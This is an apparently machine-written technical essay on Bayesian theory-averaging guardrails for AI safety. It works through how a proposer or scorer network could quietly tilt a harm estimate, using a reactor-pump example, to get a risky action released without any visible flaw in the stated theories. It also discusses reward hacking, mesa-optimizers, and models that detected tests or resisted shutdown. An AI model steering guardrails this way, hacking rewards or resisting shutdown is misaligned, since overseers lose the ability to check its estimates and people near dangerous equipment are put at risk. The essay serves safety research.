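# Safe theory formats with unrestricted networks that propose and score the theories

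## What a theory-based predictor is made of

A theory-based predictor answers questions in two stages. It first works out how plausible each explanation of its data is, then averages the answers that follow from them, weighted by plausibility. Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. A theory here is any candidate explanation of the data that yields probabilities for new questions, such as a causal diagram with numbers attached, a computer program, or a few plain sentences about how something works. Many papers call it a hypothesis.

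AI safety researchers are interested in such systems because they can restrict the theories to a language that people can read and check. But they usually leave proposing and scoring the theories to neural networks without that restriction, which raises the question of whether restricting the theories also restricts the answers. The question became current with Scientist AI, a proposal from the research organisation LawZero, but it applies to any system of this kind. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

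### Bayes' rule and the averaged prediction

Let D stand for the data and h for one theory. Before looking at the data the system gives h a weight, P(h), called the prior. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability that exactly these data would turn up if h were true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′)

The result on the left is the posterior, the weight of h after the data. The sum in the denominator runs over every theory h′ that the system admits, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1. Now take a question x and a possible answer y, and write P(y | x, h) for the probability of y if h is true. The averaged prediction is

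P(y | x, D) = Σ P(h | D) · P(y | x, h)

with the sum running over all theories h. In words: find the probability of the answer under each theory, multiply it by the theory's posterior, and add up the products. (The formula assumes that the question itself is no evidence for one theory over another, and that the data bear on the answer only through the theories.)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety reason for averaging the predictions of different theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that a certain action is harmful. Ordinary training can settle on either theory and lose the other, including the one that predicts harm. Averaging keeps that prediction and gives it half the weight.

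There is also a mathematical reason, which *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets out for theories in the form of programs. Each theory gets a prior of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. The average includes a term for the best theory, equal to its prior times the probability it gives the data, so the average can't give the data a lower probability than that term. Taking logarithms, the average loses at most ℓ bits of predictive accuracy in total compared with the best theory, where ℓ is that theory's length, however long the run of data. The guarantee doesn't cover theories left out of the average.

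### Why networks take over the sum

Nobody can compute the sum for a rich format. There are more than 10^30 possible theories of 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text, and useful theories are far longer. Even in a toy experiment by Orseau and colleagues, where an object on a small grid has 24 possible situations to react to and four possible moves, there are about 10^14 different fixed rules of behaviour. Those rules are simple enough for a single formula to sum over all of them, but in general no such shortcut exists for programs or sentences.

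A single term can also be too hard to compute. In an example from the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, it is easy to give the probability that the grass is wet if it has rained. Finding the probability that it has rained, given wet grass, is harder because you have to consider other weather that might have wetted it and the chance that somebody turned on the sprinklers. A theory about the real world leaves many such things unstated, and computing the likelihood P(D | h) requires a sum over all of them. The equations of quantum physics are short, but using them to compute the behaviour of a large molecule is infeasible.

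They propose amortized inference as a remedy, which means using a lot of compute to train a neural network once so that it can then produce approximate answers with little compute. One network learns to generate theories, ideally each with a frequency proportional to its prior times its likelihood. Another learns to answer questions directly. They add that, in practice, the likelihood of the data under a theory may also come from the question-answering network, because computing it exactly also involves an intractable sum. In that case, a trained network's estimate replaces the fixed mathematical relation between theory and data that Bayes' rule calls for.

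They acknowledge that such networks miss things. They compare the search for good theories to a nearly blind person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, never sure of having found the last one. As partial remedies, they suggest supplying the system with every theory human scientists have already proposed and putting margins of error around its probabilities. In both remedies, they treat the network's failings as ordinary inaccuracy, which more computing power should reduce.

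### The seven components

Each part of the calculation is a place where somebody could impose a restriction, or neglect to.

1. Data selection settles which observations enter D. Every record can be true and the collection still misleading, if someone picked the records that favour one theory. A restriction would fix the procedure for choosing records in advance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, include the choice of each record among the variables of their model, but leave deliberate manipulation of the data outside their analysis.

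2. The theory format is the language in which theories must be written, with any rule about what they may contain. It decides what the system can consider at all. Restricting it means rejecting any text that breaks the grammar or the rule. The 2026 paper, for instance, admits no causal model in which the system's own released predictions are among the causes of its training data.

3. The prior decides how much a theory counts before the data. To restrict it is to use a fixed formula, typically one that falls with length, in place of a network's sense of what sounds plausible.

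4. The proposer suggests which theories to consider; other names for it are proposal distribution and generator. A theory that it never suggests has no influence, whatever its posterior. Restricting it means securing coverage, the property that every theory that matters has a real chance of being proposed. Going through all the short theories in order would do this for the short ones.

5. The scorer determines how well a theory fits the data, or directly how probable it is. Under a restriction, a fixed calculation that an outsider could repeat would do this job: run the theory as a program, say, and compare its output with the records.

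6. The answerer turns a theory and a question into a probability, P(y | x, h). If the theory is a program, a restricted answerer just runs it. If the theory is a paragraph of English, something has to interpret the paragraph, and a restriction would have to pin the interpretation down.

7. The training signal is the quantity that training pushes up or down by adjusting the networks' internal parameters, and so it shapes what kind of network comes out. Restricting it means limiting what may feed into it. Bengio and colleagues demand consequence invariance in their 2026 paper: training must never favour a network because of what its answers bring about in the world.

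One network may do several of these jobs. If the same network scores theories and answers questions, a fault in it can affect the average through both jobs.

### Why designers restrict the format

The first reason is that people can read the theories. Bengio and colleagues want each theory to be a causal model made of many small mechanisms, each linking a statement to its few direct causes. This would let a user question any step and ask for more detail. If a theory contained a plan or an aim, people could look for it in the text.

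The second reason is the prior. With a prior that halves for every additional bit, a theory with ten extra bits of instructions that serve some aim starts 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without them, and an elaborate scheme would need many more than ten bits. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues used this calculation to answer a worry they credit to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the posterior might include theories that explain the data and also encode a hidden directive. They expect such a theory to fit the data less well, too, which would lower its posterior probability further. They also say that the threat needs more research.

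The length prior makes a theory less probable for each bit of extra content, but better predictions can make up for this. Ten extra bits are offset if they make the data 1,024 times more probable. Including aims can even shorten a theory. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. A good theory of a world with people in it will therefore mention what people want, and this does no harm. The prior works against aims that don't help explain the data, which is enough for the safety argument as far as the theories are concerned.

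### Where both protections stop

Unlike the theories, the networks are not written in the theory format or drawn from the length prior. A neural network consists of many numbers that an optimisation procedure has adjusted step by step. On the format, the 2025 paper acknowledges that the inference machinery "does not need to be as interpretable" as the causal structure. It compares the machinery to a physicist who knows the laws of fluid flow but judges by intuition where the water will go.

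For the second half, it proposes a shortage of computing capacity as a substitute for the prior. A network that is always short of capacity cannot run unrelated computations, such as planning a takeover, without predicting worse somewhere else. This shortage mainly discourages computations that need a lot of capacity, and raising the scores of one class of theories needs almost none. And a network that has learned to predict the consequences of actions already does most of the computation needed to tell which answers would have which effects.

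Such a shift in the scores is enough to steer the averaged prediction, which depends on the theories' weights as well as the theories themselves. By changing only the weights, a scorer can move the average anywhere between the lowest and highest answers among the proposed theories, even if there are only two. A tilt, meaning a systematic addition to some theories' scores that the data do not justify, does not change the theories' text. A proposer can get a similar effect by leaving theories out. In either case, an inspector who reads all the proposed theories will find nothing wrong with them. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues named a version of this as a remaining concern about their own design: an optimiser somewhere in the network's parameters could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers on which safety depends.

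### Hidden agency, error and bias

Hidden agency is goal-directed selection of outputs by a trained network, which nobody specified and no stated theory shows. The 2026 paper uses the term implicit agency, which LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* explains as the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. A tilt could come from hidden agency or from an ordinary mistake that happens to recur. Telling the two apart requires a definition of agency that can be applied to behaviour.

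Orseau and colleagues supply one. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that one can explain the same system either mechanically or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal, and assumes that the system picks the best action for that goal most of the time. An observer averages over many explanations of each kind to get two numbers: M_d, the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and M_g, its probability if the system is an agent. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

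P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

A falling stone is a device, since the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally short. The grid experiments quantify such classifications. The object could move in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons, and its possible goals were the balloons. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

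| Path of the object | As a device | As an agent | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, at 92% |

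The gap for the magenta balloon equals odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Random movement scores poorly under both headings.

For a predictor, the behaviour to explain is the pattern of its departures from the correct average. Ordinary error resembles the random path, because the departures go this way and that, and no rule or goal describes them well. Bias resembles the turns at the walls, because the departures follow a fixed rule, such as "score the longer theory too low", whatever the answer leads to. With hidden agency, the shortest good description of the departures names an outcome in the world, and their direction changes from one question to the next according to what would promote that outcome. Hidden agency can be clumsy, as the long way round to the blue balloon shows. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar sign of intention in 2026, in which the system reliably brings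 about something that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

Researchers disagree about what counts as goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues (2025) hold that a classifier that artificially puts double weight on one class already has a preference, and so some goal-directedness. Under the test of Orseau and colleagues, it would most naturally count as a device, because "double this class" is a complete and very short description of what it does.

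The test also has limits that matter more for a predictor than for an object on a grid. An observer needs the correct average to see departures from it, and nobody can compute that average for a rich format. The observer also needs the right list of goals, because an aim missing from the list can look like a complicated rule. For example, one object on the grid headed towards one balloon and then changed course for another. Agent explanations that allowed only one goal for the whole path scored 92.14, worse than the 64.49 for device explanations (lower is better). Once they allowed a change of goal, their score fell to 30.30.

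Bias can seriously distort a network's answers even if the network has no agency, but agency affects how the bias can be detected. An engineer can measure a fixed bias on questions with known answers and then correct for it elsewhere. A bias that depends on the outcome may not appear on those questions if their answers don't affect anything the network favours.

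## Two harmless theories and a biased choice between them

A bias that depends on outcomes can arise in a choice between only two theories, even if both are short and readable and neither mentions aims. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a factory cools a reactor with a main pump and a backup pump, and an AI agent proposes to switch the backup off for an hour. The proposal first has to pass a guardrail, a check that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Here the harm is overheating, and the guardrail blocks any action whose estimate is above 0.05.

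The system behind it has two theories about why the main pump sometimes fails. Theory A blames dirt in the cooling water. Switching off the backup doesn't affect the dirt, so the chance of overheating during the hour is 0.02. Theory B blames the load on the motor. Without the backup the main pump carries the whole load, and the chance is 0.40. Both theories are small causal diagrams with numbers attached, and both pass the format check. In every record so far both pumps were running, and under those conditions the theories predict the same rate of failure, so they give the data the same probability. Suppose the diagrams are also equally long and have the same prior. Each theory then has a posterior of one half, and the right answer is

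½ · 0.02 + ½ · 0.40 = 0.21

The guardrail blocks the action, which is the benefit of averaging that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025.

### Three ways to get the action released

A fault in any one of three components can undo this, even if the others work perfectly.

The proposer can leave out theory B. Theory A then has a posterior of 1 and the answer is 0.02. The omission need not be complete, either. If B makes up 1% of the proposer's suggestions and the system draws 50 of them, it will miss B about 60% of the time. (Sampling methods can correct for a theory that turns up too rarely, but not for one that never turns up.)

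The scorer can tilt the weights. Scores are usually logarithms, because multiplying thousands of small probabilities then becomes adding. The unit of the natural logarithm is the nat, and adding one nat to a theory's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by e, about 2.72. If the scorer adds λ nats to theory A, the answer becomes

(e^λ · 0.02 + 0.40) / (e^λ + 1)

Three nats multiply A's relative weight by about 20. Theory B's share falls from 50% to 4.7%, the answer falls to about 0.038, and the guardrail releases the action. The smallest tilt that does this brings the answer to 0.05. Solving for λ gives e^λ = 0.35 / 0.03, or about 11.7, so λ is about 2.46 nats.

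That is a small advantage, the same as A would gain from being three and a half bits shorter under a prior that halves with every bit. If the score is a sum over 10,000 records, the scorer can create it by overstating the probability A gives each record by about 0.025%, which nobody checking individual records would notice.

The answerer can ignore the theories and report any number, even if the two theories shown beside its answer are sound and have correct weights. It can also use both theories but misread one. If it takes B to imply a risk of 0.07 instead of 0.40, the average is 0.045 and the action passes. This is hard to do if B is a diagram with numbers, but easy if B is a sentence without numbers, such as "the main pump struggles under heavy load".

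### The range of reachable answers

The example generalises. Let the admissible theories give the answers p₁ to p_K to some question, and let w₁ to w_K be their weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The system's answer is Σ wᵢ · pᵢ. Free weights can put it anywhere between the lowest answer, p_min, and the highest, p_max, but never outside. To reach a target t, put the weight

(t − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

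on the theory with the highest answer and the rest on the theory with the lowest. A finite tilt never quite reaches the ends, because the other theory keeps a little weight, but a proposer that omits theories does.

A format restriction therefore constrains the answer only as far as the admissible theories agree on the question. Suppose theory B put the risk at 0.03. The right answer would be 0.025, and omitting a theory or biasing the scores could not move the answer outside the interval from 0.02 to 0.03. The guardrail would correctly release the action whatever the proposer and the scorer did. The restriction works in this case, provided that the answerer uses the theories and that the two theories don't share a mistake.

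Whether theories agree depends partly on the question. A and B agree on every record and on tomorrow's failure rate if both pumps run, but they make different predictions for an hour without the backup because nobody has ever tried it. The richness of the format also matters, because adding a theory can widen the interval but never narrow it. If a format admits every computer program, then for almost any untested question, it will contain a program that fits all the data and gives any answer you choose. Only a low prior keeps such a program from affecting the result, and an unrestricted scorer can override the prior.

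Models that perform almost equally well can give the same case very different risk estimates. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, measured this for ordinary statistical models. They took all models whose performance came within a set margin of the best one and recorded the lowest and highest risk these models gave each case, which they called the viable prediction range. In a small task with 400 data points, two models with prediction losses of 0.41 and 0.42 gave one case risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. The two models made the same yes-or-no predictions, so comparing only those would have shown no difference between them. The researchers also found near-equal models with substantially different estimates on seven real risk-assessment tasks. A mixture of models with free weights can reach every value inside such a range, which single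 models can't always do.

Their experiments on synthetic data showed the most disagreement on cases that were both unusual and close to the boundary between the two classes. This is a problem for guardrails, because unusual actions are often the ones that most need checking.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) concludes from similar findings that whoever selects a model has to choose between irreconcilable predictions. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that users who know the estimates conflict could instead withhold a prediction or pass the case to a human expert. In the pump example, the estimates range from 0.02 to 0.40, which includes the threshold, so the case would go to an engineer. Biased scores can't prevent this, because the range doesn't depend on the weights, but a proposer could prevent it by omitting theory B, which would leave 0.02 as the only estimate.

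### A more cautious guardrail

A guardrail could also use the most pessimistic theory instead of the average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. If they vote with equal weights, the majority can outvote the member who is right. But the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's. For the pumps, the highest estimate is 0.40, however the scorer weights the theories.

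Real proposers also produce implausible theories, and under this rule a single one could block every action. The paper's guardrail therefore takes plausibility into account. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate. The paper proves that after enough independent observations from a fixed source, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

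The rule uses posteriors again, so a tilt can affect it. Without a tilt, the product is 0.20 for theory B and 0.01 for theory A, so the guardrail uses B. It switches to A once the tilt exceeds the logarithm of 0.40 / 0.02, just under 3 nats.

| Tilt towards A, in nats | Weight of B | Averaged answer | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.210 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.122 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.065 | 0.40 |
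| 2.46 | 7.9% | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.038 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.023 | 0.02 |

For this pair of theories, the cautious rule raises the tilt needed to defeat the guardrail from 2.46 nats to 3. Above 3 nats, it reports a lower risk than the average does. The table also shows that partly restricting the scorer would help. With a guarantee that the scorer's errors never exceed one nat, the average would stay above 0.12 and the guardrail would hold.

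The 2024 paper's proof assumes exact posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list imperfect probability estimates as an open problem. The proof also requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. A proposer that never suggests the true theory in effect sets its prior to zero.

More data can help against a biased scorer, but only if the data distinguish the theories. The paper shows that evidence for the true theory over a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per independent observation. If B is true and that amount is 0.01 nats, about 250 observations offset a tilt of 2.46 nats. More data won't offset a tilt that the scorer applies to every record, because that tilt grows at the same pace as the evidence. While both pumps keep running, the amount is zero, so no quantity of data will separate A from B.

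### Choices across many answers

Whatever picks among K equally good theories can influence each answer by up to log₂ K bits, which is one bit for two theories and ten bits for 1,024. The influence may be smaller, because many of the theories may give the same answer. If all that matters is whether the guardrail releases the action, each answer carries at most one bit, however many theories there are.

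The bits add up over many answers. A hundred open decisions to release or block can form about 10^30 different patterns, and someone who looked at the decisions one at a time could defend every pattern. This matters for harms that need several steps. Suppose a serious accident requires somebody to switch off the backup pump, mute an alarm and close a relief valve. If independent chance errors release each action one time in ten, all three are released together one time in a thousand. A network biased towards the accident could release all three every time and still make no more errors than usual on other questions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues restricted their safety argument for Scientist AI to harms that need either many errors in the same direction or very large ones.

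This kind of coordination requires no memory or messages between answers. In the 2025 design, each answer depends only on the current question, so a network can't store a plan as it answers. But the same parameters produce every answer, so a preference built into them can influence each one.

Bayesian averaging should remove the freedom to choose between theories. Bengio and colleagues consider it critical that every question has only one correct probability, because hidden agency could exploit a choice among several. A system that relies on a single theory could defend either 0.02 or 0.40 for the pumps, but an averaging system would be wrong to give either. They note an exception for questions that assume something impossible. A conditional probability is a ratio that becomes zero divided by zero when the condition has probability zero, so training accepts any answer. They propose that a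 guardrail reject such questions.

However, a unique correct answer removes the freedom only if training enforces it. Reporting 0.038 where 0.21 is correct raises a network's expected loss on that question by about 0.20 nats. If the question is one of a million with equal weight in training, the average loss rises by only 0.0000002 nats, so training pushes against the error very weakly.

### When an error becomes agency

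This bias can arise without a goal. A proposer may omit theory B because theories about load were rare in its training data, and a scorer may favour theory A because of an accident in its parameters. These faults count as hidden agency only if the omissions or preferences depend on the effects of the answers.

Suppose two factories have the same pumps, the same records and the same two theories, A and B. In the first, releasing the action leads to outcome G, while in the second, blocking it does. A scorer with an ordinary bias tilts towards A in both factories, whereas a scorer that selects for G tilts towards A in the first and B in the second. One such pair is weak evidence that a scorer selects for G, but errors in random directions would favour G in 20 out of 20 separate questions only about once in a million times.

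Bengio and colleagues similarly define goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. Their 2026 paper formalizes this. A predictor is neutral between outcomes if it gives relabelled questions the same answers as the originals, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals whatever forecast the system releases, provided the forecast lies between ¼ and ¾. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct once released, so accuracy alone can't be used to choose between them. A neutral predictor must treat mirror-image positions symmetrically, so if it pulls the marker to the right at position 5, it must pull equally hard to the left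 at −5. It therefore can't steer the marker towards 10 from both positions, because that would mean pulling to the right at each. It can still steer the marker towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and the researchers acknowledge this gap. They also regard the definition of neutrality as a specification for designers to aim at, since it is hard to test from a network's answers alone.

### Three sources of steering

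Of the possible causes, only chance error is certain to be present. Limited training leaves inaccuracies in every network, and limited sampling misses some theories. Neither kind of error tends to correlate with outcomes. A single chance error is enough when an action can do serious damage on its own, but Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

Training can also reward a network for exploiting the scorer. If a proposer is rewarded according to the scorer's marks, and the scorer slightly overrates theories that blame dirt, training will make the proposer favor those theories until it stops proposing theory B. Researchers call this reward hacking and have observed it in systems that train against automatic scorers. The usual explanation is a badly specified reward, but *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language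 Models* (2026) adds a cause in the training process itself. It reports that updates to a language model can drift into directions that raise the score without improving real performance. Updates kept a consistent direction in clean training runs and turned sharply away from it in runs with reward hacking. If that pattern holds for proposers, engineers might notice the problem during training without knowing which theories are correct.

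A proposer with this fault steers towards high scores, which may or may not depend on events in the world. They do if, for example, managers rate the guardrail by how seldom it interrupts production. Training on those ratings will favour a network that leans towards A whenever B would stop work, although nobody asked for this. Consequence invariance forbids training on such ratings. In the 2026 paper, it also forbids engineers from choosing between versions of a network saved during training by how well their predictions did after release.

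Finally, a network can learn a goal that no one directly rewarded. The standard statement of this idea is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that do well on an objective the programmers chose. The network it finds may also be an optimiser, if it internally searches possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training, not something the programmers wrote.

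Their toy example is an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. They call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the learned objective agrees with the intended one on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. They compare it to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains with other aims, so some people decide not to have children.

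Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Orseau and colleagues judge agency from behaviour alone. The difference matters for a predictor whose learned objective matches the intended one on every question anyone has tried, because its behaviour on those questions gives no evidence that the two objectives differ.

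A predictor that learns from fixed records could have a problem like that of the red door. "Match the records" and "make the answers come true" score equally in training, since no answer can change a record of the past. After release, answers can affect events, so the two objectives can favour different answers. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised a similar concern about a question-answering system that maximises its long-term accuracy, because a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. Fixed records give the second objective no advantage over the first, so training has no particular reason to produce it, but the agent in the maze pursued red things even though that gave it no advantage either.

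There is less evidence that networks acquire unintended goals than that they hack rewards. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers "very poorly understood". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports recent findings that reward hacking is "highly generalizable". Exploiting scorers on new tasks as well as old ones looks more like a goal than an isolated fault does, but it still falls short of a preference about the world. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, or resisted being shut down. Those models had learned from human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and many had then been trained with reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI proposal would replace both kinds of training, so these experiments are at best indirect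 evidence about the predictor it describes.

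## Samplers that correct a bad proposal but not a bad score

A proposer may favour some theories because of an accident of training, reward hacking or a learned goal, but this need not bias the final answer. Statisticians routinely correct for bias in the source of their samples, and their methods work whatever caused the bias. This is the best argument for leaving the proposer unrestricted, but the correction requires exact scores and a proposer that has some chance of proposing every viable theory.

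### Importance sampling

Write s(h) for the prior times the likelihood, P(h) · P(D | h), which is the score before anyone takes its logarithm. Write q(h) for the probability that the proposer suggests h. Importance sampling draws N theories from the proposer and gives each one the weight

w(h) = s(h) / q(h)

The answer is then the weighted average

Σ w(hᵢ) · P(y | x, hᵢ) / Σ w(hᵢ)

with both sums running over the N draws. A theory that turns up ten times too often gets a tenth of the weight each time. In the long run, h makes up a fraction q(h) of the draws, so its total weight is proportional to q(h) · s(h) / q(h), which is just s(h). The proposer's preferences cancel. Dividing by the total weight also avoids the intractable sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025), a survey, notes that this estimate is biased for a finite number of draws but converges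 to the right value.

The two theories about the pump have equal posteriors and put the risk of overheating at 0.02 (theory A) and 0.40 (theory B). If the proposer suggests A 90% of the time, 1,000 draws contain about 900 As and 100 Bs. Each B has nine times the weight of an A, so the two theories have equal total weight and the estimated risk is 0.21, which is correct.

### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

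The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm gets the same result by walking from theory to theory. Each step has three parts.

1. From the current theory h, the proposer suggests another theory h′, with probability q(h′ | h).
2. The algorithm calculates the ratio r = s(h′) · q(h | h′) / (s(h) · q(h′ | h)).
3. It moves to h′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise it stays at h and counts h once more.

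The share of the walk's steps at each theory approaches that theory's posterior. If the shares already equal the posteriors, they stay that way. The walk then goes from h to h′ at a rate of P(h | D) · q(h′ | h) · min(1, r), which is the smaller of P(h | D) · q(h′ | h) and P(h′ | D) · q(h | h′). Swapping h and h′ doesn't change this, so the walk goes from h′ to h at the same rate.

When the walk is at theory A, the same proposer as before proposes B one time in ten. The acceptance ratio is 9, so the walk always accepts. At theory B, the proposer proposes A nine times in ten, but the walk accepts only one in nine of those proposals. The walk therefore leaves either theory on one step in ten and spends half its time at each.

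### A neural network as the proposer

*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) showed how well this can work in practice. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time that detectors can record when two black holes merge. A theory of such a recording is a list of numbers, including the masses of the black holes and their distance from Earth.

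The researchers used neural posterior estimation to train a network to suggest lists. This method draws a list from the prior, simulates the recording that would result, and trains the network to assign that list a high probability given the recording. The trained network suggests lists for a real recording in less than a minute. Standard physics code then calculates the likelihood of each list, and importance weights correct the network's errors.

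For one merger, the network's results differed from those of a slow standard method by an average of 0.0090 nats across the quantities of interest. Weighting cut the difference to 0.0007 nats. The team analysed 42 mergers, each with two physical models. Analysis with the slower model took about ten hours per merger, whereas standard samplers would have needed several months.

The weights also show how good the proposals were. The effective sample size,

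(Σ w)² / Σ w²

is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. It equals N if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single draw has nearly all the weight. Dividing it by N gives the efficiency, which had a median of 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one. *BilbyFlow* (2026), which describes software for the same task, counts anything above about 1% as good. When Dax and colleagues fed their network a recording that contained a burst of noise and no signal, the efficiency fell to about 0.001%, a clear warning not to trust the result.

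Even very inefficient proposals can be worth correcting. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports that weighting reduced the error of a network's worst result from 0.355 bits to about 0.01 bits, at an efficiency of 0.2%. However, the correction took 12 hours of processor time, while the network produced its raw samples in 80 seconds.

### Why a biased score survives

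Now suppose the scorer has a tilt of b(h) nats, so that it reports s(h) · e^b(h) in place of s(h). Importance sampling puts the extra factor straight into the weight. In Metropolis-Hastings, the ratio r gains the factor e^(b(h′) − b(h)). The factors cancel only if the tilt is the same for all theories. Otherwise both methods converge to the tilted posterior,

P(h | D) · e^b(h) / Σ P(h′ | D) · e^b(h′)

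If the score is tilted three nats towards theory A, more draws bring the answer for the pumps closer to 0.038 rather than 0.21, regardless of the proposer.

Both methods can divide out the proposer's bias because q(h) is known. They can't remove the score's bias b(h) this way, because nobody knows its value; if someone did, they could subtract it. The proposer may suggest theories with any probabilities, but the system must have the correct values of those probabilities. If it uses a wrong value q̃(h), a factor of q(h) / q̃(h) remains in the weight and has exactly the same effect as a tilt in the score.

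Computing q(h) can be hard when theories are texts. A language model gives a probability to each text it writes, but many texts may express the same theory, and the theory's probability is the sum over all of them. Some samplers provide no probabilities. For these, Dax and colleagues suggest training another network to imitate the samples and using it as the proposer, since its probabilities are known. How well this works depends on how well the original samples represent the posterior.

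### Noisy scores

Random errors in the scores can be harmless. This matters for likelihoods that require a sum over unstated details, such as the sprinklers in the wet-grass example. A scorer can estimate the sum from a few randomly drawn settings of those details. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, proved that Metropolis-Hastings still converges to the exact posterior when such estimates replace the true scores. The estimates must never be negative, and for each theory they must average out to the true score, up to a constant factor shared by all theories.

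The proof treats a theory and the random numbers behind its estimate as a single object. The algorithm is then an ordinary walk among these objects, with an exactly known score for each. The share of time it spends on objects that contain theory h gives h's correct posterior, because the estimates for h average out to s(h). This requires the walk to keep its estimate for the current theory until it moves. Andrieu and Roberts show that a variant that makes a fresh estimate for the current theory at every step generally converges only to an approximation of the posterior.

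*Marginal sequential Monte Carlo for doubly intractable models* (2017) notes that unbiased estimates also work in importance weights. Noise in the estimates slows both methods. *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2012) recommends using enough random draws per estimate to keep the standard deviation of the estimated log-likelihood between about 1.0 and 1.7 nats.

This result gives little support to neural scorers, because a network usually returns the same score each time it sees the same theory. Its error is then a fixed b(h), which does not average out however long the walk is.

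Adding randomness to the network wouldn't be enough either, because the score itself has to be right on average, and networks usually output its logarithm. If the logarithm is right on average but has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the score is too high on average by a factor of e^(σ²/2). If a scorer has noise with σ = 2.3 nats on theory A and none on theory B, A gains about 2.6 nats over B in the long run, which is enough to release the action in the pump example.

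### Theories that rarely turn up

The guarantee for the proposer is also limited in practice, because it applies only after very many draws. A proposer can make the required number arbitrarily large by giving a theory a small enough probability.

Suppose the proposer suggests theory B with probability 0.001. The chance that 100 draws miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 10,000 draws, the chance is less than one in 20,000. These illustrative figures show what exact scores and correct weights then give:

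| Draws | Bs among them | Answer | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.18 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.23 | 41 |

With 100 draws, the system cannot get the right answer of 0.21. It either misses B and reports 0.02, or finds B once and gives that single draw 91% of the total weight. Over many repetitions the answers average about 0.05, so using 100 draws would usually understate the risk by a lot. With 10,000 draws, the answer is roughly right.

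The effective sample size is misleading here. It is perfect when the draws have missed half of the posterior, and it collapses when B is drawn and the answer includes both theories. A proposer could therefore get the action released by omitting B, and the effective sample size would still be excellent.

Dax and colleagues expect their proposer to have coverage because the training loss becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to anything with a positive posterior. But a probability of 0.001 is enough to keep the loss finite, and the loss depends on which theories come up in a finite set of simulations.

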